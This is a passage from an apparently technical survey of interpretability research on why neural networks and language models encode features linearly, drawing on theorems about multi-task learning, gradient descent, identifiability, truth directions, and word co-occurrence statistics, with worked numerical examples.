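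Uselis and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a necessary consequence of this kind of generalisation. That seems too strong, because they assume linear readouts from the start. They have good reason to, since a powerful enough nonlinear readout could memorise the combinations from almost any code. But the assumption means the theorem explains only why linearly readable features might also add and be orthogonal, not why features are linearly readable.

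Orthogonality follows from requiring that retraining the readouts on any acceptable subset give the same result. Linear reading alone doesn't require it, since Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all the feature vectors are nearly parallel and linear readouts still work. Full orthogonality is also impossible in superposition, because a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory keeps the network fixed while retraining the readouts, whereas in practice the network is trained once on one data set, and that stability may hold only approximately.

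Real image models have some of the predicted structure. Klindt and colleagues added a vision transformer's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the transformer's vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave the same result, but adding the pictures' pixels did not work.

Uselis and colleagues measured three families of models more systematically. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. They used three sets of images that vary concepts such as shape, size and position in a grid, and estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging over all images that share it. Sums of these vectors explained 40–60% of the variance in the readouts' directions, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The ranges overlap because the image sets differ, but the trained models consistently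 exceeded the baseline. Vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09–0.12 (0 means right angles), compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

Readouts trained on 10% of the combinations were more accurate on unseen combinations when the model's vectors were closer to a sum. This is a correlation across models, so it may partly reflect that better models do better on both measures. The models are also far from the structure the theorem requires, since about half the variance is unexplained.

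*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) estimates how well a partly additive code should generalise, which the theorem doesn't cover. The estimate depends on α, the cosine similarity between a concept's offsets in two contexts, such as the offsets from circles to squares among red shapes and among blue shapes. A readout trained only on red shapes has an error rate on blue shapes of roughly Φ(−αs/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the distance between the blue squares and blue circles in standard deviations. With s = 4, the error is 2% when the offsets are parallel, 16% when α is ½ and 50% when they are at right angles. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and a threshold adjusted for the blue shapes. It suggests that generalisation worsens gradually as the offsets become less parallel, so a network can gain from a code that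 is only approximately linear.

### Learning many tasks at once

There is some direct evidence that training finds linear codes when tasks share the same underlying variables. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) scrambled five hidden variables into a sparse code with nearly 200 dimensions. They trained feedforward networks on this code to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a random flat boundary the five variables lay on.

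Johnston and Fusi then trained linear readouts of the layer before the output on one half of the range of the variables and tested them on the other half. On the scrambled input, such readouts did much worse in the untrained half. After the network had learned a single task, this layer encoded little beyond the answer to that task. After eight tasks, readouts for new yes-or-no questions were more than 90% accurate in the untrained half. After nine, readouts of a variable's exact value explained over 80% of its variance there, even though the tasks had only yes-or-no answers.

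One explanation is that many questions about five variables have correlated answers. The output layer takes weighted sums, so a five-dimensional linear code can supply most of the information needed to answer them all, and training strengthens that shared part. Linear readouts trained on the whole range could already answer such questions from the scrambled code. The network could therefore have kept that code, which makes its change to a linear one more informative.

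The result depends on the tasks. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space of the variables into cells and labelled each cell yes or no at random. Networks trained only on these random tasks didn't recover the original variables. But the code remained strongly linear in networks that learned 15 flat-boundary tasks alongside 45 random ones.

Yang and colleagues obtain a similar dependence mathematically for a simple network without activation functions. At the end of training, the similarity between a concept's offsets in two contexts is

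α = (1 − √(ν_in·ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in·ν_out))

where ν_in and ν_out measure how strongly the concept interacts with the context in the inputs and in the training targets, relative to the concept's own effect. If ν_in is 1, the offsets in the raw inputs are at right angles. Targets with ν_out = 0.04 then give α = 0.67, and targets with no interaction make the offsets parallel. Labels that treat each concept separately, like Johnston and Fusi's flat boundaries, can therefore straighten out a tangled input. But this means that the researchers' choice of tasks supplied part of the linearity in these experiments.

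### From images to sequences

The results on images don't transfer automatically to sequence models. Uselis and colleagues studied one vector per image, which linear readouts use directly. In a language model, only the last activation is read out this way, and the unembedding gives a separate reason for features to be encoded linearly there. Activations in the middle layers feed nonlinear blocks, so the theorem's assumption of linear readouts doesn't hold for them.

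Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, extended the many-task experiment to recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers. Their networks received a series of noisy, scrambled observations of a hidden point and had to report which side of each of several flat boundaries the point was on. Vafidis and colleagues prove that a network that gives the correct probabilities must encode the best estimate of the point if there are at least as many boundaries as the point has dimensions and the boundaries face in enough different directions.

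The proof works because the network's probability that the point lies above a boundary can be converted into a distance from that boundary. If the probability is 84%, the network's best estimate of the point is one standard error above the boundary. The distances to enough boundaries determine the point's position. This requires noise, since without it every probability would be 0 or 1, whatever the distance. When the output function has the usual S shape, its inputs are roughly proportional to these distances, so a weighted sum of the network's activations recovers the point.

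In the experiments, recurrent networks generalised to new regions once there were at least as many tasks as dimensions, but they needed more tasks to represent the variables orthogonally. Transformers learned orthogonal codes with only as many tasks as dimensions. The many-task result therefore extends to networks that process sequences. But the theorem applies only to the state that the output layer reads, and the networks were trained on labels that the researchers supplied, not on next-token prediction.

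Yang and colleagues tested large pretrained models, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 for language. In both, activation functions made concept offsets less parallel, and removing these functions made linear probes generalise better. The link between parallel offsets and generalisation therefore seems to hold for language too, but this doesn't show that the link is why language models have linear codes.

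Othello-GPT's outputs don't satisfy the conditions of the many-task results, because the legality of a move doesn't have a flat boundary in the space of boards. The network's middle layers may come closer to satisfying them. A neuron can detect one pattern of discs with just a weighted sum and a threshold, so that task does have a flat boundary. If such neurons detect most of the thousand or so patterns that can make a move legal, the middle layers serve hundreds of flat-boundary tasks that share the same 64 squares, much as in the networks where Johnston and Fusi saw linear codes form. However, Johnston and Fusi chose their tasks in advance, whereas Othello-GPT learned its board code at the same time as the neurons that read it. If its early layers had begun with a different code, the later neurons might have adapted to that code instead.

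## Do next-token prediction and gradient descent produce linearity?

Training could favour linear encodings even if they didn't help later layers. A language model computes its predictions from its last activation using dot products, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors in those products in small steps. Several teams have proved that dot products and gradient descent can together make features linear, but their proofs cover only the last activation and rely on strong assumptions about the data.

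### Constant odds give parallel offsets

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) starts from a simplified model of text. In this model, each token has a yes-or-no value for every concept, such as being royal or being male, and no two tokens share the same combination of values. "King" is royal and male, while "woman" is neither. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next token is royal but not whether it is male. The probabilities of the next token depend only on which concepts the context settles and what values it gives them.

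The language model in this theory has one vector h for each kind of context and one vector u for each token. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(h·u), as in the last step of a transformer. Training can move every vector freely because no network computes h from the text. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linearity doesn't depend on the architecture. But without a network, nothing in the theory corresponds to a middle layer.

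Their log-odds theorem concerns contexts that leave a concept open. Suppose 60% of the people in the texts are male, whether or not they are royal. In a context that leaves gender open, a well-trained model should then prefer "king" to "queen" by 60 to 40, and "man" to "woman" by the same odds. Taking logarithms turns the odds into dot products:

h·(u_king − u_queen) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

h·(u_man − u_woman) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

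If this is true for every such context, the two offsets have the same dot product with every vector h that leaves gender open. Their projections onto the subspace spanned by those vectors are therefore equal, but their components orthogonal to it can differ in any way.

This restriction is serious because a gender feature is useful mainly in contexts that settle gender, such as "The king's wife is the". The theorem excludes these contexts because one of the two tokens has probability zero, which makes the log-odds infinite. If men and women were equally common, both dot products would be 0, so the offsets would have no component in the subspace and the theorem would give no information about their direction.

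The assumption of constant odds is also strong. When the context establishes that a person is royal, "man" and "woman" both have probability zero, so the data doesn't determine their ratio, yet the theorem requires the model's ratio to be 60 to 40 there too. The odds also vary in real text, since rulers are more often male than passers-by are. When a concept depends directly on n others, Jiang and colleagues prove only that its offsets, again after a projection, lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. For n = 12 that limit is 4,096, the full width of many language models.

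### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues' main result covers the contexts that settle the concept. Let m be the vector of a context that settles gender as male, f the vector of one that settles it as female, and v the offset u_king − u_queen. The model's ratio of "queen" to "king" is exp(−m·v) in the male context, and its ratio of "king" to "queen" is exp(f·v) in the female one. Both ratios should be zero, so the loss to minimise is

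exp(−m·v) + exp(f·v)

This is the loss of a linear classifier with weights v that must score m positive and f negative. No finite v reduces the loss to zero, so gradient descent keeps making v longer. Its direction converges to the one that separates m from f by the widest margin, as Soudry and colleagues proved for such classifiers in 2018. The offset u_man − u_woman has the same loss with the same m and f, so it converges to the same direction from any starting point, as long as the context vectors stay fixed.

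For example, let m = (1, 1), f = (−1, 1) and v = (a, b). Then the loss is exp(−a−b) + exp(−a+b). Increasing a always reduces it, while the best value of b is 0. Suppose the king–queen offset starts at (0, 2) and the man–woman offset at (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. With very small steps, when each reaches a = 5, they are at about (5, 0.02) and (5, −0.01), less than half a degree apart. They are nearly aligned long before a reaches 10, because going from a = 5 to a = 10 takes roughly 150 times as long as reaching a = 5.

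Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which gradient descent updates the context vectors too. If all the vectors start at right angles to each other with suitable lengths, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions, the token offsets also align with the context offset m − f. They align because each step adds a multiple of the context offset to the token offset and a multiple of the token offset to the context offset. One could then use the same direction to read the gender encoded in an activation and to change it.

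These proofs cover one concept, two contexts and only the tokens that should have probability zero. A model in real training must also fit finite odds and many other concepts. Jiang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the zeros dominate because they require the largest dot products. But few continuations of natural text are strictly impossible, and a small positive probability requires only a finite dot product, which many directions can produce. The range of contexts also matters. In an illustration with three concepts, training on too few kinds of context left the offset for one concept dependent on the value of another.

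### Simulations and a check on LLaMA-2

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of concepts that influence one another. They hid some values in each combination and trained the vectors to predict the full combination. They then measured the average cosine similarity between offsets for the same concept.

| Simulation | Among token offsets | Among context offsets | Between token and context offsets |
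|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, complete data | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 7 concepts, the optimiser Adam | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

With complete data, the offsets became nearly parallel even though the concepts depended on each other and so violated the assumption of constant odds. This supports the view that gradient descent independently contributes to linearity. The rows with missing combinations are closest to language, because most combinations of concepts have no word. In those rows, the token offsets stayed fairly parallel, but the context offsets were much less parallel. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have needed more training, or that the missing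 combinations introduced further zero probabilities that disturbed the alignment.

They also tested whether context offsets align with token offsets in LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. To get a context offset for translation, they averaged the difference between the model's activations for the same passages in two languages. The French–Spanish context offset was more similar to the token offsets for French–Spanish and related language pairs than to those for unrelated concepts.

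A second test used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "too wide" and "too narrow". The difference between the two activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.042 with the offset between the differing words, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs. Random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so the match is better than chance but very small. The model can still predict well, because long vectors can have a large dot product even when almost at right angles. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of natural language, and note that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. They also say the partial alignment strongly validates the theory, which seems too generous because, under the theorem, the similarity should approach 1.

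The theory also predicts that unrelated concepts will have orthogonal offsets, and in LLaMA-2 the offsets are nearly orthogonal. This is weak support, because later work by Golechha and Nandi, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions.

### What equal predictions determine

If two models make exactly the same predictions and one encodes a feature linearly, does the other have to as well? Statisticians call a property identifiable when the predictions determine it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma gave a partial answer in 2021, and its core is a short calculation. Suppose two models with d-dimensional activations h and h′ give every token the same probability in every context. For any token y and a fixed reference token 0, the log-odds must agree:

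h·(u_y − u_0) = h′·(u′_y − u′_0)

The columns of matrices L and L′ are the offsets of d tokens from token 0 in the first and second models, with the tokens chosen so that the offsets in the first model are linearly independent. Because the models make the same predictions, their last activations h and h′ for any text satisfy Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′. It follows that h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′, so the same matrix converts the second model's last activation into the first's for every text. If the activations also span all d dimensions, this matrix is invertible. A feature that is linearly readable in one model is then linearly readable in the other, and parallel offsets remain parallel. But lengths and angles can change, because stretching the activations along one axis and shrinking the token vectors to match leaves all predictions the same. So if unrelated concepts are orthogonal in trained models, the predictions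 alone can't explain it.

The calculation requires token offsets in d independent directions. This is a mild requirement for language models, which usually have far more tokens than dimensions, but Othello-GPT doesn't meet it. Its 60 move tokens give at most 59 independent offsets, while its activations have 512 dimensions. The last activation could therefore change along at least 453 independent directions without affecting any prediction.

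*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) works out what remains true in such cases and when the two models have different widths. Only the parts of the activations and token vectors that affect the dot products have to be related by a matrix. Suppose the activations have three dimensions and all token offsets lie in a plane. The coordinate perpendicular to that plane could then be any function of the text, however nonlinear, without changing the predictions. Offsets that are parallel in one model have to be parallel in the other only within the part that affects the dot products.

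Marconato and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the subspaces involved, either all models with the same predictions represent a given question linearly or none do. An example is the question "Is the text written in English?", asked after a text. A model represents this question linearly, in their sense, if a fixed matrix and a constant convert its activation after the text alone into its activation after the text and the question. The conversion needs to hold only in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. A linear readout of the first activation can then give the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the model has received the question.

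For a given question, models that make the same predictions therefore either all have this kind of linearity or all lack it, whatever their architecture or optimiser. The theorem doesn't determine which, and it requires exactly equal predictions, which separately trained models never have. Marconato and colleagues point out that published plots of whole activations often show parallel offsets, although equal predictions don't guarantee this when some dimensions are unused. They suggest that these models may have no unused dimensions, or that the training algorithm or architecture makes parallel offsets more likely. Jiang and colleagues' theorem about gradient descent describes one possible bias of this kind.

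### Concepts as log probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the activation to the concepts behind the text more directly. Their concepts can take several values and influence each other in any way, and a token need not reveal them all. For a model that predicts the next token perfectly, they derive

h ≈ A·[log p(c | context)] + b

The bracket is a list with one entry for every combination c of concept values, and A and b are the same for all contexts. For a single yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to the concept's log-odds. A context that makes "male" 9 times as likely as "female" moves the activation by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units along the gender direction, and odds of 99 to 1 move it by 4.6. Independent clues multiply the odds, so their contributions to the log-odds add, which gives a natural reason for features to add.

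Under this result, the activation is a linear function of the list, but the reverse isn't true. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, so A compresses a list of about a million numbers into a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues' corollary about probes therefore concerns pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept.

The approximation also requires that the context and next token together reveal the concepts almost with certainty, and that the reference tokens used in the proof barely change the concepts' probabilities on their own. The matrix A is built from these small changes, so for a given unembedding, the part of the activation that depends on the concepts gets smaller as the data better meets the second condition.

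In simulations by Liu and colleagues, linear probes became more accurate as the observed text contained more information about the concepts, which the theory predicts. They also trained a linear classifier for each of 27 concepts in models from the Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each classifier's weights aligned with the offset for its own concept and much less with the other offsets. This is a lenient test, because they used the same word pairs to compute each offset and train its classifier, and unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional activations.

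### How a small transformer learns a truth direction

The theories so far leave out the computation inside the network. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) includes it by analysing a transformer small enough to understand completely. The paper studies how the model encodes whether a statement is true, which linear probes can decode from many language models even though no single next token reveals it.

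Their explanation starts from the premise that false statements tend to occur together in the data. If so, a model that has just processed one can predict the next statement better by expecting it to be false too. As evidence, they use news articles with labels for whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This supports the premise only indirectly, because an event can also get this label when a true sentence reports that it didn't happen.

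The artificial training data consists of sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can therefore use the first attribute to adjust how much probability it gives the correct second attribute. When there are many possible attributes, this reduces the average loss on the last token by 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but by only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

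Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward network on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ = 0.99. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false sequences. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false sequences.

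The mechanism depends on cancellation in the attention layer, which roughly averages the vectors of the first subject and attribute. Training makes the main component of a subject's vector approximately the negative of the same component in its correct attribute's vector, so the two nearly cancel only when the pair is true. Linear probes could separate true from false pairs only after normalisation, the step that rescales each activation to a standard length. Before that step, they could do no better than always guessing the more common class.

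We can see why with two invented coordinates. The first is the part that cancels, and the second is a part that all sequences share. A true sequence is at (0, 1), while false ones are at (3, 1) or (−3, 1), depending on the mismatch. The true point lies halfway between the two false ones, so no linear readout can separate it from both. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the true point at (0, 1) but moves the false ones to (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.95, 0.32). The second coordinate is now 1 for true sequences and 0.32 for false ones, so a linear readout can separate them.

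In this model, normalisation therefore converts a difference in length into a difference along a direction. It also makes the model's predictions more confident after a true statement, because dividing by a smaller length increases the token scores. Most current transformers also normalise the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward block, so a linear probe on the raw stream could miss a feature that is encoded linearly in the block's input.

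Ravfogel and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with fixed vectors and uniform attention, that three large gradient steps produce the structure that makes true pairs cancel. This holds even if every training sequence is true. In the fully trained transformers, however, the linear code appeared at ρ = 0.999 but never at ρ = 1. When the team let attention change in the simplified model and trained it only on true sequences, it learned to attend only to the current token, which removed the information needed to check the first statement. A network that learns its attention therefore seems to need some false examples to learn to represent truth.

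The two phases also appeared in small transformers with feed-forward networks and 2, 5 or 9 layers, trained on English sentences about one type of fact at a time. In LLaMA3-8B, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to increase the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This is consistent with the explanation from co-occurring statements, but Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect LLaMA to use the same mechanism as their small model.

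*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses gradient descent in a small transformer with attention, a residual stream and normalisation. A typical prompt is "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", where the answer is "Beijing". After training on questions and answers, the model retrieves a vector for the task "capital of" and adds it to the vector for China. However, the proof assumes that the input already represents concepts as orthogonal vectors, so it shows that gradient descent can learn to use a linear code, but not that it creates one.

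### From the last layer to the middle

Jiang et al., Marconato et al. and Liu et al. all study the activation passed to the unembedding, and their assumptions don't constrain earlier layers. Lee et al. warn that citing these last-layer theorems to justify linear methods in earlier layers goes beyond what the theorems establish.

The surveyed evidence for linear codes is strongest in the middle layers, although the theory predicts them in the last layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through the network. A study of six behaviours, including truthfulness and sycophancy, found that probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Most of the nonlinear codes in the survey came from last layers. The difference between middle and last layers is often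 only one of degree, though. In LLaMA3-8B, Ravfogel and colleagues' truth probes were more than 95% accurate in both.

Lee and colleagues discuss a proposal by Skean and colleagues (2025), who use information theory, geometry and measures of stability to explain why middle layers often give better representations. The proposal doesn't explain why those representations are so often linear.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the last layer's activation is used only to predict the next token, whereas later positions can read a middle layer's activations through attention. The mood of a review may affect the wording fifty tokens later but hardly affect whether the next token is "the". Training then favors keeping the mood in the middle layers but does little to preserve it in the last one. The theorems guarantee linearity only for concepts that help predict the next token, so they don't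 imply that mood should be easy to read from the last layer.

Attention also complicates comparisons of steering across layers. A vector added to the final layer's activation can directly change only the scores for the next token. The same vector added in a middle layer passes through more computation, and attention also carries its effects to later positions. Steering can therefore work better in a middle layer even if the encoding there is no more linear than in the final layer.

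These points may explain why the last layer performs worse, but not why the middle layers encode features linearly. Part of the reason may be that the residual stream is a running sum, so the unembedding also reads a middle layer's output unless later layers cancel it. Training may therefore push middle layers to write information about the next token in a linear form. This wouldn't apply to information that only later layers use.

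Othello-GPT represents both which moves are legal and who owns each disc. The best possible prediction gives every illegal move a probability of zero, which is the situation in Jiang and colleagues' theorem about gradient descent. In each position, the unembedding has to score every legal move far above every illegal one, so we should expect legality to be close to linear in the last activation. Whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent doesn't distinguish one move token from another, yet the network encodes the board linearly in its middle layers and seems to use it there. The last-layer theorems therefore don't explain the linear code for the board. An explanation based on gradient descent would have to cover how this code and the middle-layer neurons that use it develop together during training.

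## Does linearity come from the training data?

Word vectors had parallel offsets years before transformers existed. The models that produced them had no layers to read from and learned only from how often two words appear close together in text, so regularities in these counts may explain why some features are linear. Calculations from the counts also predict when an encoding will be curved. They work best for properties of words and explain much less about properties that a model must compute, such as who owns a disc in Othello.

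### From counts to coordinates

Let P_i be the probability that a word picked at random from a text is word i, and P_ij the probability that two nearby words are i and j. If writers placed words independently, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M has a row and a column for every word, and its entries measure the departure from independence:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

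The entry is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. When the departure from chance is small, the entry is close to the pointwise mutual information, ln(P_ij/(P_i·P_j)). For words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts, the pointwise mutual information is 0.69.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector. Gradient descent increases the dot product for words that appear together and decreases it for words paired at random. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the dot products with the lowest loss equal the words' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. But reaching that optimum can take about as many dimensions as there are words. Word vectors usually have only a few hundred, and the result doesn't determine which approximation training finds.

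Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that matches it when the dot products are small, and weighted the word pairs so that every entry of M counts equally. Training then minimises

Σ (w_i·w_j − M_ij)², summed over all pairs of words

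The solution comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that M only rescales: multiplying the list by M gives the same list times a number λ, the eigenvalue. With d dimensions, the best word vectors use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, one for each coordinate. If each eigenvector has length 1, then

coordinate k of word i = √λ_k × (entry for word i in eigenvector k)

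The whole set of vectors can also be rotated, since this leaves the dot products unchanged. When training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns the coordinates one after another, beginning with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. In training on Wikipedia, the first three coordinates corresponded to biography, government and geography.

The approximation is good. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, and vectors calculated directly from M solved 66.3%. Vectors calculated in the same way from the pointwise mutual information solved only 8.4%. The logarithm is very negative for pairs of words that almost never appear together, so the calculation wastes most of its dimensions on fitting those pairs.

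### Two attributes make a parallelogram

Suppose four words differ in two attributes. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let g be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. Suppose the entry of M for two words is a·r·r′ + b·g·g′, with a and b positive, so that sharing an attribute makes two words appear together more often.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | a + b | a − b | −a + b | −a − b |
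| queen | a − b | a + b | −a − b | −a + b |
| man | −a + b | −a − b | a + b | a − b |
| woman | −a − b | −a + b | a − b | a + b |

Multiplying this matrix by the list of royal values, (1, 1, −1, −1), gives the same list times 4a. The list of gender values, (1, −1, 1, −1), comes back multiplied by 4b. The other two eigenvalues are 0. Each list has length 2, so we halve it, multiply by the square root of its eigenvalue, and get √a·r and √b·g as the coordinates:

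king (√a, √b), queen (√a, −√b), man (−√a, √b), woman (−√a, −√b)

The offsets from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" are both (2√a, 0), so the four words form an exact parallelogram. A weighted sum of the coordinates gives either attribute. If a is larger than b and the vectors have only one dimension, they encode only royalty, and "king" and "queen" have the same vector.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why real counts might look like this. It treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, each of which influences the neighbouring words independently of the others. The ratio P_ij/(P_i·P_j) is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute, as in the example, apart from some terms that don't affect the parallelogram. With d attributes there may be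 2^d words, but their vectors fit in d + 1 dimensions.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, had earlier derived exact analogies from a condition on the text itself. For example, "crown" must be more likely to appear near "king" than near "queen" by the same ratio as it is near "man" than near "woman", and the two ratios must also match for every other word. This condition is close to the constant odds that Jiang and colleagues assume for language models. In Korchinski and colleagues' model, it follows from the independence of the attributes.

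The logarithm is essential because it removes products of attributes. If both values of each attribute are equally common, the ratio has the form (1 + s·r·r′)(1 + t·g·g′), which expands to include the term s·t·(r·g)(r′·g′). Factoring the ratio would therefore add a coordinate proportional to r·g. Scaled to ±1, this coordinate is 1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man", so king − man + woman is 3 while queen is −1, and the analogy fails. On Wikipedia, the logarithm gave more accurate analogies than the raw ratio. The colour of a disc in Othello is a product of the same kind as r·g.

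The result still holds well when a vocabulary lacks words for most combinations of attributes, as real vocabularies do. Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, deleted 85% of the 4,096 possible words at random and added noise to the counts, and the analogies remained excellent. They also deleted the most direct evidence for a relation, which for gender is the entries that link pairs such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Accuracy on Wikipedia hardly changed. In a vocabulary with 8 attributes, such a deletion affects only 256 of 65,536 entries, and the gender of "king" is still evident from how often it appears near every other masculine or feminine word. Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that analogies also still work when the sentences containing such pairs are removed from the corpus before training.

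### Four seasons make a circle

Attributes such as the time of year have no two opposite values. Take the four seasons in order, and let the entry of M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The first row is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, and each later row is the previous one shifted by a place. The eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the word vectors are:

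| Word | λ = 2.2 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| summer | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| autumn | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| winter | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The coordinate with eigenvalue 2.2 is the same for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The pair of coordinates with eigenvalue 0.8 places the seasons in order around a circle of radius 0.63. The pair's eigenvalues must be equal because shifting every season forward by one leaves the matrix unchanged but turns the eigenvector that peaks in spring into the one that peaks in summer. The coordinate with eigenvalue 0.2 alternates from one season to the next, which bends the circle slightly out of its plane.

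Four evenly spaced points on a circle, such as the seasons, are also the corners of a square. In the plane of the circle, spring − summer + autumn therefore equals winter, as it would if the seasons had two binary attributes. Distinguishing a circle from two binary attributes requires more words, such as the twelve months.

### Months, years and places

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) develop this example into a general theory. They assume translation symmetry, meaning that the strength of association between two words depends only on how far apart the things they name are in time or space. This is roughly true of months in Wikipedia, where January and February are associated about as strongly as any other neighbouring pair.

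For any cycle with this symmetry, the eigenvectors are waves. One pair of coordinates goes round once a year, the next twice a year, and so on. If the association between months decays exponentially with the time between them, the size of the nth wave is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

where σ is the decay distance in half-years. Slow waves are therefore the largest, and a plot of the two leading coordinates shows a plain circle. The faster waves appear as ripples when more coordinates are included.

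Years have a beginning and an end, so their curve doesn't close. Its leading coordinate runs from the oldest years to the most recent, the next rises and falls once along the way, and further coordinates add smaller, faster waves. Words for places form a curved sheet for the same reason.

A linear probe can still recover a date or a latitude from a curved encoding of this kind, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that the squared error of the best such probe shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of coordinates the probe uses and D is 1 for time and 2 for maps. Halving the error should therefore take roughly twice as many coordinates for years and four times as many for places. Whether such an encoding counts as linear depends on the definition, since a linear probe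 can recover the year accurately even though no single direction contains the whole curve.

They compared the predictions with word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google language model, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In both, the months lay on a circle in calendar order and the years on a rippled open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading coordinates varied slowly across the map, as expected if the association between two states depends only on their distance apart.

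The departures from the theory have identifiable causes. The word vector for "May" is out of place because "may" is also a verb, so the team left it out when they computed the circle. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve. Gemma splits years into digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. For the states, the team discarded Gemma's leading coordinate, which mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The theory also predicts the waves' relative sizes better than their absolute sizes.

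To test whether the circle depends on months appearing together in text, the team set the 144 matrix entries that link months to 0, the value for unrelated words. The paper describes the test as removing all sentences that mention two months together, but deleting those sentences would have pushed the entries towards −2. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000, still had the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original values of the erased entries.

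Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words and the twelve months were enough to recover the order of the months, while the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Because so many words depend on the season, the eigenvalues for the yearly wave are large, and changing 144 of 625 million entries barely affects them. Vectors with 25,000 dimensions could have reproduced the data with those entries still erased, so the recovery depends on compression.

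This is good evidence that the circle in word vectors arises from the vocabulary as a whole. It is weaker evidence about language models, because nobody retrained Gemma on the altered statistics.

### When features help each other

The small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues arranged independent features to limit interference, but sometimes merged correlated features into one. The team suspected a link with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most.

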